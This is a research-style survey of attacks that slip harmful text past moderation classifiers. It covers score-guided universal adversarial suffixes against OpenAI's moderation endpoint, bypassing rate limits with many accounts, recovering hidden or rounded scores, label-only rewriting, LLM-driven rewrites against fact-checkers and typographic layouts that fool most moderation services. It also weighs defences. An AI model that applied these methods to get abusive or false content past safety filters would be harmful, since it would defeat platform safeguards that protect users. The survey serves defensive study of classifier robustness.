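Operators have trouble spotting this kind of attack, because a person training a copy sends thousands of unrelated texts, much as a busy forum does. *Caliber* concludes that a provider can't reliably separate copying from heavy legitimate use. It proposes making the answers to a suspicious account less accurate by a controlled amount, which would also harm any honest customer flagged by mistake. He et al. tested a blunter version that added noise to every customer's answers. Noise that cut transfer on the news task from 47.5% to 20.0% also cut the service's own accuracy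 from about 94% to 76%.

### Published scores as free labels

An attacker doesn't have to make any calls if somebody has already published the target's outputs. Perspective could be copied this way, using scores that Hartmann and colleagues released so that it could still be studied after its closure. Between May 22 and August 28, 2026, they sent it the contents of 77 public datasets and obtained scores for 5,897,618 texts. Repeating this would take 68 days at one query per second, or 16 years under Datumbox's limit.

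For each text, the release gives the time of the query and scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. It leaves out the texts, partly to avoid spreading abusive material. To train a copy, a person has to download the original datasets and match the records by their identifiers, and some social media posts may no longer be available. Neither step requires querying Perspective, so its quota doesn't apply.

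Attackers probably gain little from copying Perspective, because no site will be running it once it closes. A copy might still work as a surrogate for other models trained on similar comments, but attackers can download some of those models, such as Detoxify, and test on them directly.

Researchers have more use for a copy, because they could try new misspellings on it. But a copy that matches Perspective on millions of ordinary comments may still score a disguised word differently, a difficulty He and colleagues also ran into. Adding Perspective's scores for disguised texts to the training data would help, and people who still have a key can collect these scores until the service closes. At one query per second, they could collect 600,000 in a week.

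## OpenAI's moderation endpoint: an attack that needed thousands of requests

Copying a classifier takes thousands of queries, but the attacker makes them only once and can then use the copy to disguise any number of texts. Another way to disguise many texts with one set of queries is to search for a single addition that gets almost any text past the classifier. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) did this to OpenAI's free moderation service in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*.

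The attack targeted text-moderation-007, which OpenAI called its "most robust moderation model to-date" at release. OpenAI has since replaced it. In *Rate limits for omni-moderation based on tier?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user reports that requests for the old text-moderation models now fail because the models no longer exist. The success rates below therefore describe a model that is no longer in use, but the query counts are still useful because the current service returns the same kind of scores that guided the search.

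### A search guided by scores

In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues lowered toxicity scores by adding common English words, which they chose by a fixed rule, to a text. Hayase and colleagues used the service's scores to choose what to add. Their program appends an arbitrary string of tokens to the harmful text, tries versions that each change one token, and keeps the ones that score lower, then repeats from the best version so far. It needs no gradients or surrogate model.

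The harmful text itself doesn't change. Readers see every word of it, followed by what looks like gibberish.

The service flagged each category of harm separately, using thresholds that could differ between categories and that OpenAI didn't publish. The team therefore tried to minimize the sum of all the scores. Suppose a text scores 0.70 for harassment and 0.40 for violence, a total of 1.10. A new token that lowers the violence score to 0.35 brings the total to 1.05, so the program keeps it, even if neither flag changes. The team counted a text as a success only when the service raised no flags.

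### One addition for every text

The texts were 574 short harmful strings from an earlier study of attacks on chatbots. For the universal attack, in which one addition has to work on any text, the team picked 20 strings at random to guide the search and tested the result on the other 554.

Each round of the search made 640 queries, trying 32 candidate additions on all 20 strings and averaging the totals. The service accepted up to 32 texts per request, so a round took 20 requests. After 100 rounds, or 2,000 requests, the search had found a 20-token addition that left 99.2% of the held-back strings unflagged. Finding a five-token addition took 2,000 rounds, or 40,000 requests, and it left 94.8% unflagged.

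The team also searched for a separate addition for each string. Each candidate then needs one query instead of 20. Ten rounds take ten requests, which contain 320 queries in total.

These rates include the 197 of 574 strings (34%) that the service had failed to flag before the team added anything. The last column below estimates how often each attack worked on the strings that the service would otherwise have flagged. It uses the earlier formula for evasion rates and assumes that those 197 strings stayed unflagged.

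| Attack | Requests | Queries | Unflagged | Estimated success on strings caught at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, 20 tokens | 2,000 | 64,000 | 99.2% | 99% |
| Universal, 5 tokens | 40,000 | 1.28 million | 94.8% | 92% |
| One string, 20 tokens | 10 | 320 | 91.4% | 87% |
| One string, 5 tokens | 10 | 320 | 83.8% | 75% |

The correction barely changes the result for the longer universal addition, but it takes almost nine percentage points off the attack that takes the least effort. If an attacker had sent all 574 strings unaltered, a third would have got through.

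The strings were also short, at most about 40 tokens, so a 20-token addition made up at least a third of every text. The same addition might have much less effect at the end of a 300-token post, where the classifier has far more harmful material to process. The held-back strings came from the same collection as the 20 that guided the search, so the 99.2% measures how well the addition works on similar texts.

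Hayase and colleagues also ran the search for single strings on Llama Guard 7B, an early version of the open-weight model. After 320 queries per string, 87% of the strings got through with 20 tokens and 59% with five, compared with 91% and 84% for OpenAI's model. The gap narrowed as the search went on. The paper doesn't give Llama Guard's miss rate on the unaltered strings. If it was also 34%, the five-token attack worked on 38% of the strings that Llama Guard caught, half the rate for OpenAI's model. That extra resistance gives little protection when the attacker can run Llama Guard at home and let the search continue.

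### When a universal addition pays for itself

The universal attack takes 64,000 queries, while a search for a single post takes 320, so the universal attack isn't worth running for one post. But the universal search happens only once. After 200 posts, the two methods have used the same number of queries. After 10,000 posts, the universal addition averages about six queries per post and still has the higher success rate.

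The attacker can also share the addition with other people. If a thousand people, including the attacker, each add it to one post, the other 999 don't need to make test queries, so a rate limit on their accounts doesn't affect them. A list of misspellings can be shared in the same way, but someone has to build it word by word, and it helps only with the words on it.

But every post now contains the same odd string, and a site that notices the string can block it. Microsoft's moderation service, for example, accepts a customer's own blocklists along with the text, according to its reference page, *Content Safety Service*. One new entry on such a list blocks every later post that contains the string. If the site adds the entry before the 200th post, the attacker would have used fewer requests by disguising each post separately. The five-token addition is shorter and easier to overlook, but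 it took 20 times as many requests to find, so it has to survive about 4,000 posts before it saves any requests.

A site can look for such additions before it knows any of them. Hayase and colleagues note that a perplexity filter would detect their attack. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and it is very high for a run of apparently random tokens. An attacker could adapt, they add, by searching for additions that read more naturally, but this rules out most candidates and would probably take more queries. The filter can also flag honest users' text, since product codes, usernames and comments that mix languages can look just as random.

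### Requests, texts and tokens

The 2,000 requests and the 64,000 queries are the same attack, and the difference matters as soon as someone sets a limit. These are the times for one account under a limit of one request a second and a limit of one text a second:

| Attack | One request a second | One text a second |
|---|---|---|
| Universal, 20 tokens | 33 minutes | 18 hours |
| Universal, 5 tokens | 11 hours | 15 days |
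| One string | 10 seconds | 5 minutes |

The attack suits batching well because the 640 queries in a round don't depend on each other's answers. An attacker with 20 accounts could send one request from each and finish a round in a second, which would shorten the attack from 33 minutes to less than two. More accounts wouldn't help under this limit, because each round needs the scores from the one before.

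A token limit should cancel the advantage of batching, but the service's count may sometimes be wrong. In *Content Moderations Endpoint*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer sent the old model a batch of 32 strings with about 6,100 tokens in total. The service counted 194,560 tokens, 32 times the real number, and refused the request. It accepted the same text as one long string.

If the service counted this way, batching reduced the number of texts an account could test. The limit was 150,000 tokens and 1,000 requests a minute. With texts of 40 tokens each, a batch of 32 would have counted as 40,960 tokens, so an account could have tested about 117 texts a minute in batches, compared with 1,000 one by one. The developer suspected a bug. Whatever the cause, the rule would have slowed an honest site that checked comments in batches as much as it slowed an attacker.

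### The current model and its scores

OpenAI's current model is omni-moderation-latest. It still returns a score for each category, and developers can now get the same scores along with a chatbot's reply, without a separate moderation request. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and warns customers that they may then need to adjust rules based on the scores. An upgrade could also stop an attacker's stored addition from working. Upgrades have been slow so far. The model's page lists only one dated version, from September 2024.

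Attacks that rely on scores still work on the newer model. When Becker and colleagues repeated the HateBench study in 2026, an attack that replaces words with synonyms succeeded on 85% of hateful texts and took an average of 446 queries per text. That success rate is about five percentage points lower than the earlier result for the old model, but the samples of texts were different, so the newer model may be no harder to attack this way. The universal search is a different attack, so these figures don't measure how well it would work now.

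OpenAI allows accounts in its highest tier 500,000 tokens a minute, 50 times the free allowance. If the test texts average 40 tokens, including the addition, the 64,000 queries contain 2.56 million tokens, which would take 4.3 hours on a free account and about five minutes in the highest tier. Both figures assume that the service still accepts 32 texts per request and counts their tokens correctly. With one text per request, a free account would reach its cap of 5,000 requests a day, and the attack would take 13 days. If the service counted batches as it did for the developer with 32 strings, the attacker would have to use smaller batches and need at least a day and a half.

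Some accounts get less than the published allowance. In *Moderation API always returns 429*, a forum user whose account showed a limit of 5,000 tokens a minute couldn't get any requests through. Another user said that the service is free but works only for accounts that have bought credit. If so, an attacker who wants many accounts would have to buy credit for each one, which may deter more people than the rate limit does.

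### Four services compared

The other large providers count usage differently. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety takes one text per request. Microsoft's training exercise *Lab 3.4 Content Safety with Azure AI Foundry before production* lists limits of five requests a second on the free tier and 1,000 every ten seconds on the standard tier. The free tier also allows 5,000 text records a month, each up to 1,000 characters long. Customers can't exceed that allowance and pay later, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*.

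Google also requires a separate request for each text, as Google Cloud's *Moderate text* explains. Amazon accepts ten texts of up to one kilobyte each per request, according to AWS's *DetectToxicContent*, but publishes no fixed rate for real-time requests. Instead, AWS's *Guidelines and quotas* describes "dynamic throttling", in which Amazon gradually processes more of a customer's requests if it has spare capacity.

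| Service | Published limits | Requests for 64,000 queries | Time for one account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, free | 250 requests a minute, 5,000 requests a day, 10,000 tokens a minute | 2,000 | 4.3 hours |
| OpenAI, highest tier | 5,000 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute | 2,000 | 5 minutes |
| Azure, free | 5 requests a second, 5,000 texts a month | 64,000 | 13 months |
| Azure, standard | 1,000 requests every 10 seconds | 64,000 | 11 minutes |
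| Google Cloud | 600 requests a minute, 800,000 a day | 64,000 | 1.8 hours |
| Amazon Comprehend | no fixed rate | 6,400 | 1.8 hours at one request a second |

The times show only how long each service would take to answer 64,000 queries. Nobody has shown that that many queries would be enough to find a universal addition for these models.

Azure's free tier is the only one here that would stop the universal search, because it allows only 5,000 texts a month. At five requests a second, an attacker would use these up in 17 minutes. The allowance would still cover 15 searches of 320 queries each, so it would hardly hinder someone with a few posts to disguise. An attacker with a budget can pay for the standard tier and finish the universal search in a few minutes.

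OpenAI also gives higher rate limits to customers who pay more, and legitimate customers complain about the price. The developer who started the thread on omni-moderation's limits needed about 100,000 requests a day, but a new account allowed only 10,000. Paying a total of $50 removed the daily cap, but the errors continued because the account could still send only 20,000 tokens a minute. The developer objected to having to pay $1,000 up front for the highest tier. Some apps could still exceed that tier's limit of 500,000 tokens a minute, which allows only 15 texts of 32,000 tokens each.

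Spending the same $50 would cut the universal search from 4.3 hours to 2.1. A tighter token limit would slow the attacker further, but the existing limits were already blocking this developer, who apparently only wanted to screen ordinary traffic.

### Hiding or rounding the scores

The search depends on scores, so a provider could hinder it by no longer returning them. In the example with a total of 1.10, the attacker would see only that the service flagged the text for harassment and violence, both before and after the useful change. Most single-token changes would leave the flags the same, so the attacker couldn't tell which ones helped.

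Ilyas and colleagues got around this problem for images by testing 50 noisy copies to estimate each score. If something similar worked for text, the universal search would take 3.2 million queries instead of 64,000. On Google's service, it would take four days instead of under two hours. That delay would be inconvenient, but it wouldn't rule out a search whose result works on thousands of posts.

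The universal attack may not need those extra copies, because it already tests each candidate on 20 texts. The attacker can count how many get through and use that count as a rough score from 0 to 20. The score might not change for a long time at the start, and including a few borderline texts would help. Hayase and colleagues didn't test their attack without scores, so we don't know how much slower it would be.

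Rounding the scores is a milder measure. OpenAI's and Amazon's sample scores run to many decimal places, while Google's have two. Rounding to two places usually hides an improvement of 0.003 on a single text, but an attacker who averages the scores of 20 texts can usually still detect it. If a new token lowers all 20 scores by 0.003, about six of them will cross a rounding boundary and appear to fall by 0.01, so the average still falls by about 0.003. Rounding hides more when the texts are so clearly harmful that every score stays at 1.00, but an attacker can begin with less harmful ones.

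Azure goes further and, according to the reference page, gives each text one of four severity levels in each of four categories: hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. If an attacker numbers the levels from 0 to 3 and adds up the four results, the total can take only 13 values. That should slow a search that improves the text one token at a time, although an attacker who averages over many texts would recover some of the lost detail here too.

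Honest customers would lose little if the provider rounded the scores. A site with a threshold of 0.8 works the same whether the score is 0.86 or 0.8599265510337075. They would lose much more if the provider returned only a flag, because every site would have to accept the provider's threshold. Google tells customers to test the service and choose thresholds that suit their business, and a sample program from AWS prints every label that scores above 0.2, far below Talk's default. Without scores, sites also couldn't send posts in the uncertain middle range to human reviewers or put the worst posts at the top of the queue. OpenAI recommends using the scores for routing posts and for review queues.

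A provider might try to keep the flexibility by letting each customer set a threshold and returning only the decision. This protects the scores only if the threshold is hard to change. An attacker who can change it for every query can test whether a text scores above 0.50, then above 0.25 or 0.75, and so on, finding the score to two decimal places in seven queries. The universal search would then take 448,000 queries, or about 12 hours at Google's rate of 600 a minute. A provider could prevent this by allowing only one threshold change a day, and few honest sites need to change theirs more often.

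## Attacks limited to ten submissions or fewer

Even the 320-query search for a single text would take 32 days through a posting form that allows ten posts a day, and the form wouldn't return the scores that guide the search. An attacker limited to such a form needs a method that works with very few yes-or-no answers. Since 2022, researchers have cut the number of queries per text from about 1,000 to ten, and in one case to one. They did this mostly by doing more of the work without querying the target, so a low query count doesn't mean an attack took little effort.

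### Saving queries with labels alone

Attacks that have access only to the classifier's labels usually start by replacing words with random synonyms until the label changes, then use their remaining queries to make the text more like the original. *TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) does the second step with fewer queries.

Their program represents each word as a vector and gives similar vectors to words with similar meanings. If the original word at position i has the vector eᵢ and its replacement has e′ᵢ, the edit is the difference pᵢ = e′ᵢ − eᵢ, which is zero for an unchanged word. The program looks for the edits that minimise

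−λ₁ × similarity + λ₂ × Σ ‖pᵢ‖² + λ₃ × Σ |γᵢ|

where the λs are fixed weights and γᵢ is the size of edit i. The similarity term rewards a text whose overall meaning stays close to the original. The middle term penalises replacements that are far from the words they replace, and the last one pushes small edits to zero so that fewer words change.

An attacker can compute all of this on their own machine. They query the target only to check that each new version still gets the wrong label, so the attack doesn't need scores. TextHoaxer improves a single candidate text, whereas an earlier label-only attack kept a population of candidates and used queries on each.

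Ye and colleagues gave both attacks 1,000 queries per text, which they call a tight budget. Against a BERT model that rates film reviews, TextHoaxer changed 11.9% of the words and the earlier attack changed 14.5%. Their success rates were the same because every attack in the comparison started from the same random replacements. The two attacks also tied when people ranked altered versions of 20 texts by how well they kept the meaning. *HQA-Attack* (2024) later argued that TextHoaxer still wastes queries because its gradient estimates are inaccurate.

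A thousand queries is a tight budget by the standards of this research, but at ten posts a day it would last 100 days. The team also tried a budget of 100 on one set of reviews, which would still take ten days. The procedure is also rather pointless through a posting form, because it starts with a clumsy version of the text that already gets past the filter. On a real site that version would already be public, and many attackers would stop there.

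### Learning the replacements in advance

Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, got the average down to 27.49 queries by reusing replacements that had worked before. Their target was a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The program first builds a dictionary of word replacements and scores each one:

score = C + L + F − S

C is the drop in the classifier's confidence in the right label, and L is a separate estimate of how much the replacement matters to the decision. F is how often the replacement has changed the label, and S is a penalty for changing the meaning. The program also adjusts the score as the replacement succeeds or fails in later attacks.

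To attack a new review, the program applies the highest-scoring replacements until the label changes, then undoes any that were unnecessary. These steps appear to need only labels, although building the dictionary requires the classifier's confidence. The attack succeeded on 99.7% of reviews. In the same test, TextFooler averaged 107 queries and TextBugger 735.

The figure of 27.49 queries excludes preparation. Before the test, the program had practised on 2,000 other reviews. Without that practice it needed 29.11 queries, so most of the saving comes from the dictionary. By the paper's estimate, building a full dictionary requires scoring about 250,000 pairs of words, which takes under an hour on one powerful graphics processor. Scoring them through a form that allowed 50 posts a day would take almost 14 years, even if each pair needed only one query and the form returned scores.

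The attacker therefore has to prepare on a model other than the target. When the team built the dictionary on a similar model, or surrogate, and skipped the practice reviews, the attack on the real target needed 31.22 queries and succeeded 97.7% of the time. Sending that many queries would take one day at 50 posts a day, or four days at ten. The surrogate has to resemble the target, though, because the best replacement for a word differed between types of classifier.

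Attacking a moderation system would probably be harder. Changing 5% of the words in a film review, as this attack did, lets the program replace several words, but 5% of a ten-word insult is less than one word. Five English teachers also described the altered reviews as "clunky" and "unnatural", although they gave them the original label 95.6% of the time on average.

The dictionary can also be used for defence. The team's method looks for known replacements in incoming text, restores the likely originals in several combinations, and takes a majority vote of the classifier's outputs. On reviews altered by TextFooler, it achieved an F1 score of 97.4 out of 100. It scored 99.4 against the team's own attack, but there the defender had the attacker's exact list. A real site would have to build its own list, which might not overlap with the attacker's.

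### Whole rewrites with a limit of 50 queries

A language model can rephrase a sentence in many ways, so an attacker who uses one needs no dictionary. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) used this idea in TREPAT, an attack they present in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*. They estimated that social media sites allow 10 to 100 posts a day, and they limited their main tests to 50 queries per text.

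TREPAT splits a text into fragments and asks a language model to rephrase each one. The simple version submits the rephrased text as it is. The full version breaks each rephrasing into small changes, such as one phrase swapped for another, and uses beam search to find a combination that fools the classifier. The team compared both with BERT-ATTACK, an older program that ranks words by deleting them and then replaces the most important ones. These are the success rates against classifiers built from BERT:

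| Task | Average length | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT, full | TREPAT, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda in news sentences | 24 words | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Fact-checking with evidence | 41 words | 30.9% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Rumours in Twitter threads | 320 words | 5.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Hyperpartisan news articles | 709 words | 0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

BERT-ATTACK failed on every news article because it ran out of queries. Ranking 709 words by deleting each in turn takes about 710 queries, but the limit was 50. A modified version that chose words at random instead of ranking them succeeded on 11.0% of the articles. Against a classifier built from Gemma 2B, a larger language model, this random version succeeded on 27.8% of articles and beat both versions of TREPAT. Some of TREPAT's advantage over BERT-ATTACK on long texts therefore comes from not using queries to rank words.

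Przybyła and colleagues also tested limits of 10, 100 and 250 queries, but they report exact success rates only for 50. They compared the four limits using a score that multiplies success by similarity in meaning and in spelling. Both versions of TREPAT scored clearly higher than the older attacks between 10 and 100 queries. BeamAttack, which was designed for unlimited queries, had an advantage only at 250.

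The combined score matters because rewriting can change what a text says. On propaganda, the simple version succeeded more often than the full one, but its texts were less similar in meaning to the originals, scoring 0.54 out of 1 compared with 0.71. Word replacement can also change meaning. In one of the paper's examples, BERT-ATTACK changed a film's year from 1986 to 1987. Two linguists compared successful texts from TREPAT and the best older attack. Where they had a preference, they preferred TREPAT's for meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task.

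TREPAT works within a realistic number of posts but still needs the classifier's score. Its developers deliberately kept that requirement so that services could use TREPAT to test their own classifiers, while outsiders couldn't use it directly against a website.

### Ten answers of true or false

In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked four fact-checking systems without scores, using at most ten queries per text. The systems take a political claim, look up evidence and answer true or false. Three of them, Verifact, Perplexity and ICL, are modern and combine a web search with a large language model. The fourth, ClaimBuster, is older and looks for matching words.

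The attack uses two instances of GPT-4o. One rewrites the claim, and if that attempt fails, the other revises the instructions for the next rewrite based on all previous attempts. A rewrite succeeds only if the system gives the wrong answer and the text passes automatic checks that it is fluent and still makes the same claim.

The team ran a simpler version with no second model and fixed instructions. They also ran TextBugger and three other word-level attacks on a surrogate model, then tested the outputs on the real systems. The last column shows the guided attack's results with a defence in place.

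| System | Best word-level attack | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Rewriting, revised instructions | After the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.16% | 14.55% | 19.95% | 10.43% |
| ICL | 3.90% | 20.11% | 30.35% | 10.57% |
| Verifact | 2.18% | 35.92% | 40.34% | 20.77% |
| ClaimBuster | 26.56% | 95.02% | 97.02% | 58.28% |

Most of these percentages are consistent with counting only the claims that each system had classified correctly before the attack, such as 412 out of 500 for Verifact. If so, the systems' ordinary mistakes don't inflate the results, unlike in Yang and colleagues' retest of TextBugger. The ClaimBuster figure is harder to interpret because Bethany and colleagues counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer. ClaimBuster often gave that answer when the wording changed, usually because it failed to find a match, which is a different error from labeling a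 false claim as true.

The word-level attacks were at a disadvantage, and the paper acknowledges that the comparison is uneven. These attacks need scores, so they couldn't query the real systems and ran against a surrogate instead. An attacker could query a surrogate without limit, but the ten-query limit seems to have applied there too, and ten queries aren't enough to rank the words of a typical claim by deletion. The results show that a ten-query limit defeats these particular programs, but an attacker who made more queries to the surrogate might have got more than 3.90% past the modern systems.

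### What the feedback added

The version with fixed instructions also had up to ten queries per claim, although the paper calls it "non-iterative", and it stopped as soon as one rewrite worked. Its success rate of 14.55% to 35.92% on modern systems is therefore for up to ten different rewrites per claim, and the paper doesn't measure how well this version would do with only one.

Revising the instructions added 4.42 percentage points on Verifact, 5.40 on Perplexity and 10.24 on ICL. The paper's discussion gives the smallest gain as 5.35 points, which doesn't match its results. It also describes revision as most helpful against the most robust systems, but Perplexity was the most robust and the gain on ICL was almost twice as large.

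Some of these gains may come from learning to pass the checks on meaning and fluency, rather than from the target's answers. The attacker runs these checks privately, and the second model sees the results after each attempt. The attack also uses a query on every rewrite, including those that fail the checks. An attacker who ran the checks first could save the ten submissions for rewrites that pass.

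The guided attack reached 60% to 75% of its final success rate within four attempts. On Verifact, it succeeded within four submissions on roughly 24% to 30% of the claims. The team expects submissions beyond the tenth to add less than two percentage points to the success rate. A full attempt costs 30 to 50 cents in GPT-4o fees and takes 45 to 90 seconds, so an attacker limited to ten posts a day would spend most of the day waiting for the next allowance.

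The evidence is weakest on whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. GPT-4o judged its own rewrites for this, alongside two other automatic measures, but nobody checked the successful ones by hand. The successful rewrites tended to be longer, more complicated and more hedged than the originals. A statement that something "reportedly" happened is easier to defend than a statement that it happened, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable for the weaker claim.

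### Simplifying the text before checking it

Because successful rewrites were hard to read, the team had GPT-4o put each claim into simple, direct language before it reached the fact-checker. This lowered the attack's success rate on ICL from 30.35% to 10.57%, a drop of about 20 percentage points, which the paper's abstract reports as a 65.18% reduction. The success rate roughly halved on Verifact and Perplexity, and fell by two fifths on ClaimBuster.

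The defence appears to have been tested on rewrites that the attacker had already finished. An attacker who knew about the defence could use the same ten queries against the simplifier and the fact-checker together to look for wording that gets past both. The paper also doesn't report how simplification affects accuracy on ordinary claims. A large platform would need to run a language model on every post to simplify them all, although it could simplify only those that are unusually hard to read.

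### One submission

Yang and colleagues attacked moderation systems directly and reported results for one and three submissions. They used typographic layout to hide harmful words from classifiers but keep them readable to people.

Nearly all the preparation involved people instead of classifiers. The team started with 108 layouts and asked 120 participants which ones made the harmful content easier to recognise. They showed the best 21 to another 250 people and kept the ten in which at least 80% recognised the content. Paying the participants $8 an hour would cost about $1,070, assuming the longest expected survey times. An attacker would have to do this only once, without querying any moderation system.

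For the test with one submission, the team used the layout that people had recognised most often, at 92%. The results cover ten of the thirteen systems. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest miss rate across five categories of harm:

| System | Misses on unaltered text | Misses with one submission |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 11.4–39.1% | 83.3–88.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0–8.0% | 88.2–93.2% |
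| Perspective | 5.6–38.4% | 94.1–99.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0–10.9% | 95.6–97.7% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 2.8–21.7% | 95.5–100% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 2.8–22.5% | 97.1–100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0–24.6% | 98.5–100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.3–25.4% | 100% |
| Enkrypt AI | 2.8–34.8% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25.0–55.1% | 100% |

Ordinary misses explain little of the evasion rate here, though they could explain most of it for TextBugger. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite caught every unaltered example of hate speech but only 11.8% of them after the layout changed. The earlier formula, applied to each category, gives a success rate of about 81% to 86% on texts that Azure would otherwise have caught, and 88% to 93% on those that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would have caught.

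Those two systems did best against the attack, but which is better depends on a site's priorities. Azure caught slightly more of the altered texts but missed far more of the unaltered ones, including 39.1% of insults. Azure's lead may also be partly luck, since its highest detection rate, 16.7% for sexual content, represents six of 36 texts. In a separate test with the same layout and sentences of up to 20 words, Azure missed between 95.8% and 100%. The paper acknowledges that results vary between settings but doesn't explain this difference.

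### Checking the claims about three submissions

With three submissions, the attacker tries up to three layouts in order and stops when one gets through. The paper's abstract says that three queries kept detection "below 1% across evaluated systems" while over 86% of people recognised the content. The detailed results support a weaker claim. After one submission, seven of the ten systems still caught more than 1% of the texts in at least one category. Two more attempts would lower those figures, but the paper shows the three-submission results only in a graph, and its text says that evasion reached "up to" 100%, which describes the best case and not how the other systems did.

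The paper also understates one of its results. It describes 83.33% as the highest evasion rate its strongest layout achieved with one submission, but in the results table that figure is the lowest among all 50 combinations of system and category.

Four older open classifiers, two of them from Detoxify, resisted better than most of the newer systems. They caught 15% to 20% of the altered texts when the attacker had one submission and 12% to 16% when the attacker had three. If each new layout had an independent chance of fooling them, they would have caught fewer than 1% of the texts in all three tries. When these classifiers catch a text in one layout, they seem likely to catch it in the others too. They are hardly a better choice overall, since they missed about a third or more of the unaltered texts.

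The recognition rates come from people who knew they were looking for harmful content. Other participants, who saw only harmless text, reported harm about 3% of the time, which suggests that people weren't answering yes to everything. But people scrolling through a busy page pay less attention, so fewer than 92% might notice the message. That would matter less to someone insulting a particular person, who needs only one reader.

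### A limit on volume can't stop a first attempt

In the time formula, Q = 1 for an attack that works on the first submission, so no rate limit delays it. The limit only caps how many harmful posts each account can publish. If a site allowed ten posts a day and the results in the table held, about eight or nine would get past Azure, and all ten would get past Llama Guard 3. An attacker who needs ten submissions for each text would publish at most a few posts a day, and often none.

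Yang and colleagues chose small numbers of submissions partly because repeated attempts can lead to account restrictions or human review, but an attack that succeeds on the first attempt gives a site no failed attempts to react to. Human reviewers would recognise most of these posts, but they don't see posts that the classifier confidently passes. The site may learn of such a post only when a reader reports it.

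The remaining option is to make the classifier read text as people see it. Yang and colleagues consider several ways to do this and favour changing the model. Adjusting the threshold helped little on Azure and Perspective and made the classifiers less accurate. Removing formatting from posts before checking them would block some layouts but not others, including one that about 80% of people can read. Prompting a language model to watch for such tricks depends too much on the exact wording and doesn't carry over to new layouts.

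Instead, they recommend training classifiers on altered texts and adding layout rules, so that the same words get the same score however they appear on the page. They report no test of this defence, so its effect on ordinary posts is unknown, and it could flag innocent posts with unusual layouts. It also requires access to the model, so a site that rents a classifier has to wait for the vendor to add it. The team did not tell the vendors about the attack before submitting the paper, arguing that no single company could fix a weakness they all share, but it promised to notify all six.

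## When flagged submissions cost more than others

Most attacks fail several times before they succeed. On a posting form, each failure is a submission that the site has flagged as harmful, and the site may respond by restricting or closing the account. Two attacks that use the same number of queries can therefore carry very different risks for the attacker's account, depending on how many submissions are flagged.

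Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that researchers had misjudged attacks by counting only total queries. They proposed this measure instead:

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the total number of queries, flagged or not, and c₀ is the base cost of each one, such as computing, bandwidth or waiting under a rate limit. Q_flagged is the number of queries that the target labels as harmful. Each of those has an extra cost, c_flagged, on top of c₀, such as a share of the cost of an account that the site will soon close.

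Whether a submission counts as flagged depends only on the classifier's label. A picture of a puppy counts as flagged if the classifier mistakes it for nudity, and an abusive text that evades the classifier counts as unflagged.

c_flagged depends on the route the attacker uses. A scoring service has little reason to penalise flags, because its honest customers routinely send it harmful texts. On a posting form, flags may be the attacker's largest burden.

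### Forty-nine accounts for one picture

Debenedetti and colleagues tested attacks on image classifiers that return only a label. The attack that needed the fewest queries, RayS, took a median of 328 to make a classifier mislabel a photograph without changing any pixel by more than 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The photographs were harmless, so the team counted a query as flagged if the classifier returned the photograph's original class. By that measure, 244 of the 328 queries were flagged.

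At 50 posts a day, one account would need seven days to make 328 queries. But if the site closes an account after five flags, an attack that draws 244 flags needs 49 accounts (244 / 5 = 48.8). The daily limit then hardly matters, since each account makes only six or seven posts before it closes. If a new account costs the attacker $2, each flag costs 40 cents and the whole attack costs about $98.

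The other attacks in the comparison had 50% to 84% of their queries flagged. Many of them repeatedly look for the point where the label changes between two pictures, the original and a heavily altered version that already passes. The quickest way to find that point is to test the midpoint and discard half the range each time, and about half of those tests are flagged.

### Dropping eggs from the bottom floor

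Debenedetti and colleagues compare this search to a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. With plenty of eggs, the quickest method is to start halfway up. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time until it breaks.

A flagged query corresponds to a broken egg. An attacker who starts from the version that passes and moves towards the original in small steps gets only one flag per search, but may need many more queries. With two eggs, the attacker can take large steps until the first flag, go back one large step and continue in small ones. For a range divided into 10,000 steps, the costs are:

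| Search | Queries at most | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the range | 14 | about 7 |
| Large steps, then small steps | 200 | 2 |
| Small steps only | 10,000 | 1 |

The team rebuilt several attacks around these searches and cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The number of extra unflagged queries varied much more:

| Attack and search | Flagged queries | Unflagged queries |
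|---|---|---|
| RayS, two step sizes | 1.8 times fewer | 8% fewer |
| RayS, small steps only | 2.4 times fewer | 3.4 times as many |
| OPT, two step sizes | 4.1 times fewer | 4.6 times as many |
| OPT, small steps only | 7.3 times fewer | 352 times as many |
| HopSkipJump, small steps only | 1.6 times fewer | 1,419 times as many |

The first version of RayS is better than the original on both counts, partly because it stops a search once the result is good enough. It would need 28 accounts at five flags each, and the second version would need 21. OPT's largest saving in flags, however, requires about 1.7 million unflagged queries, which would take one account 92 years to post at 50 a day.

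The team also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images. The original RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, while the new version needed 311, 79 of them flagged. The new version thus avoids 93 flags but makes 86 more queries. Under the cost formula, it is cheaper whenever a flag costs at least as much as the base cost of a query.

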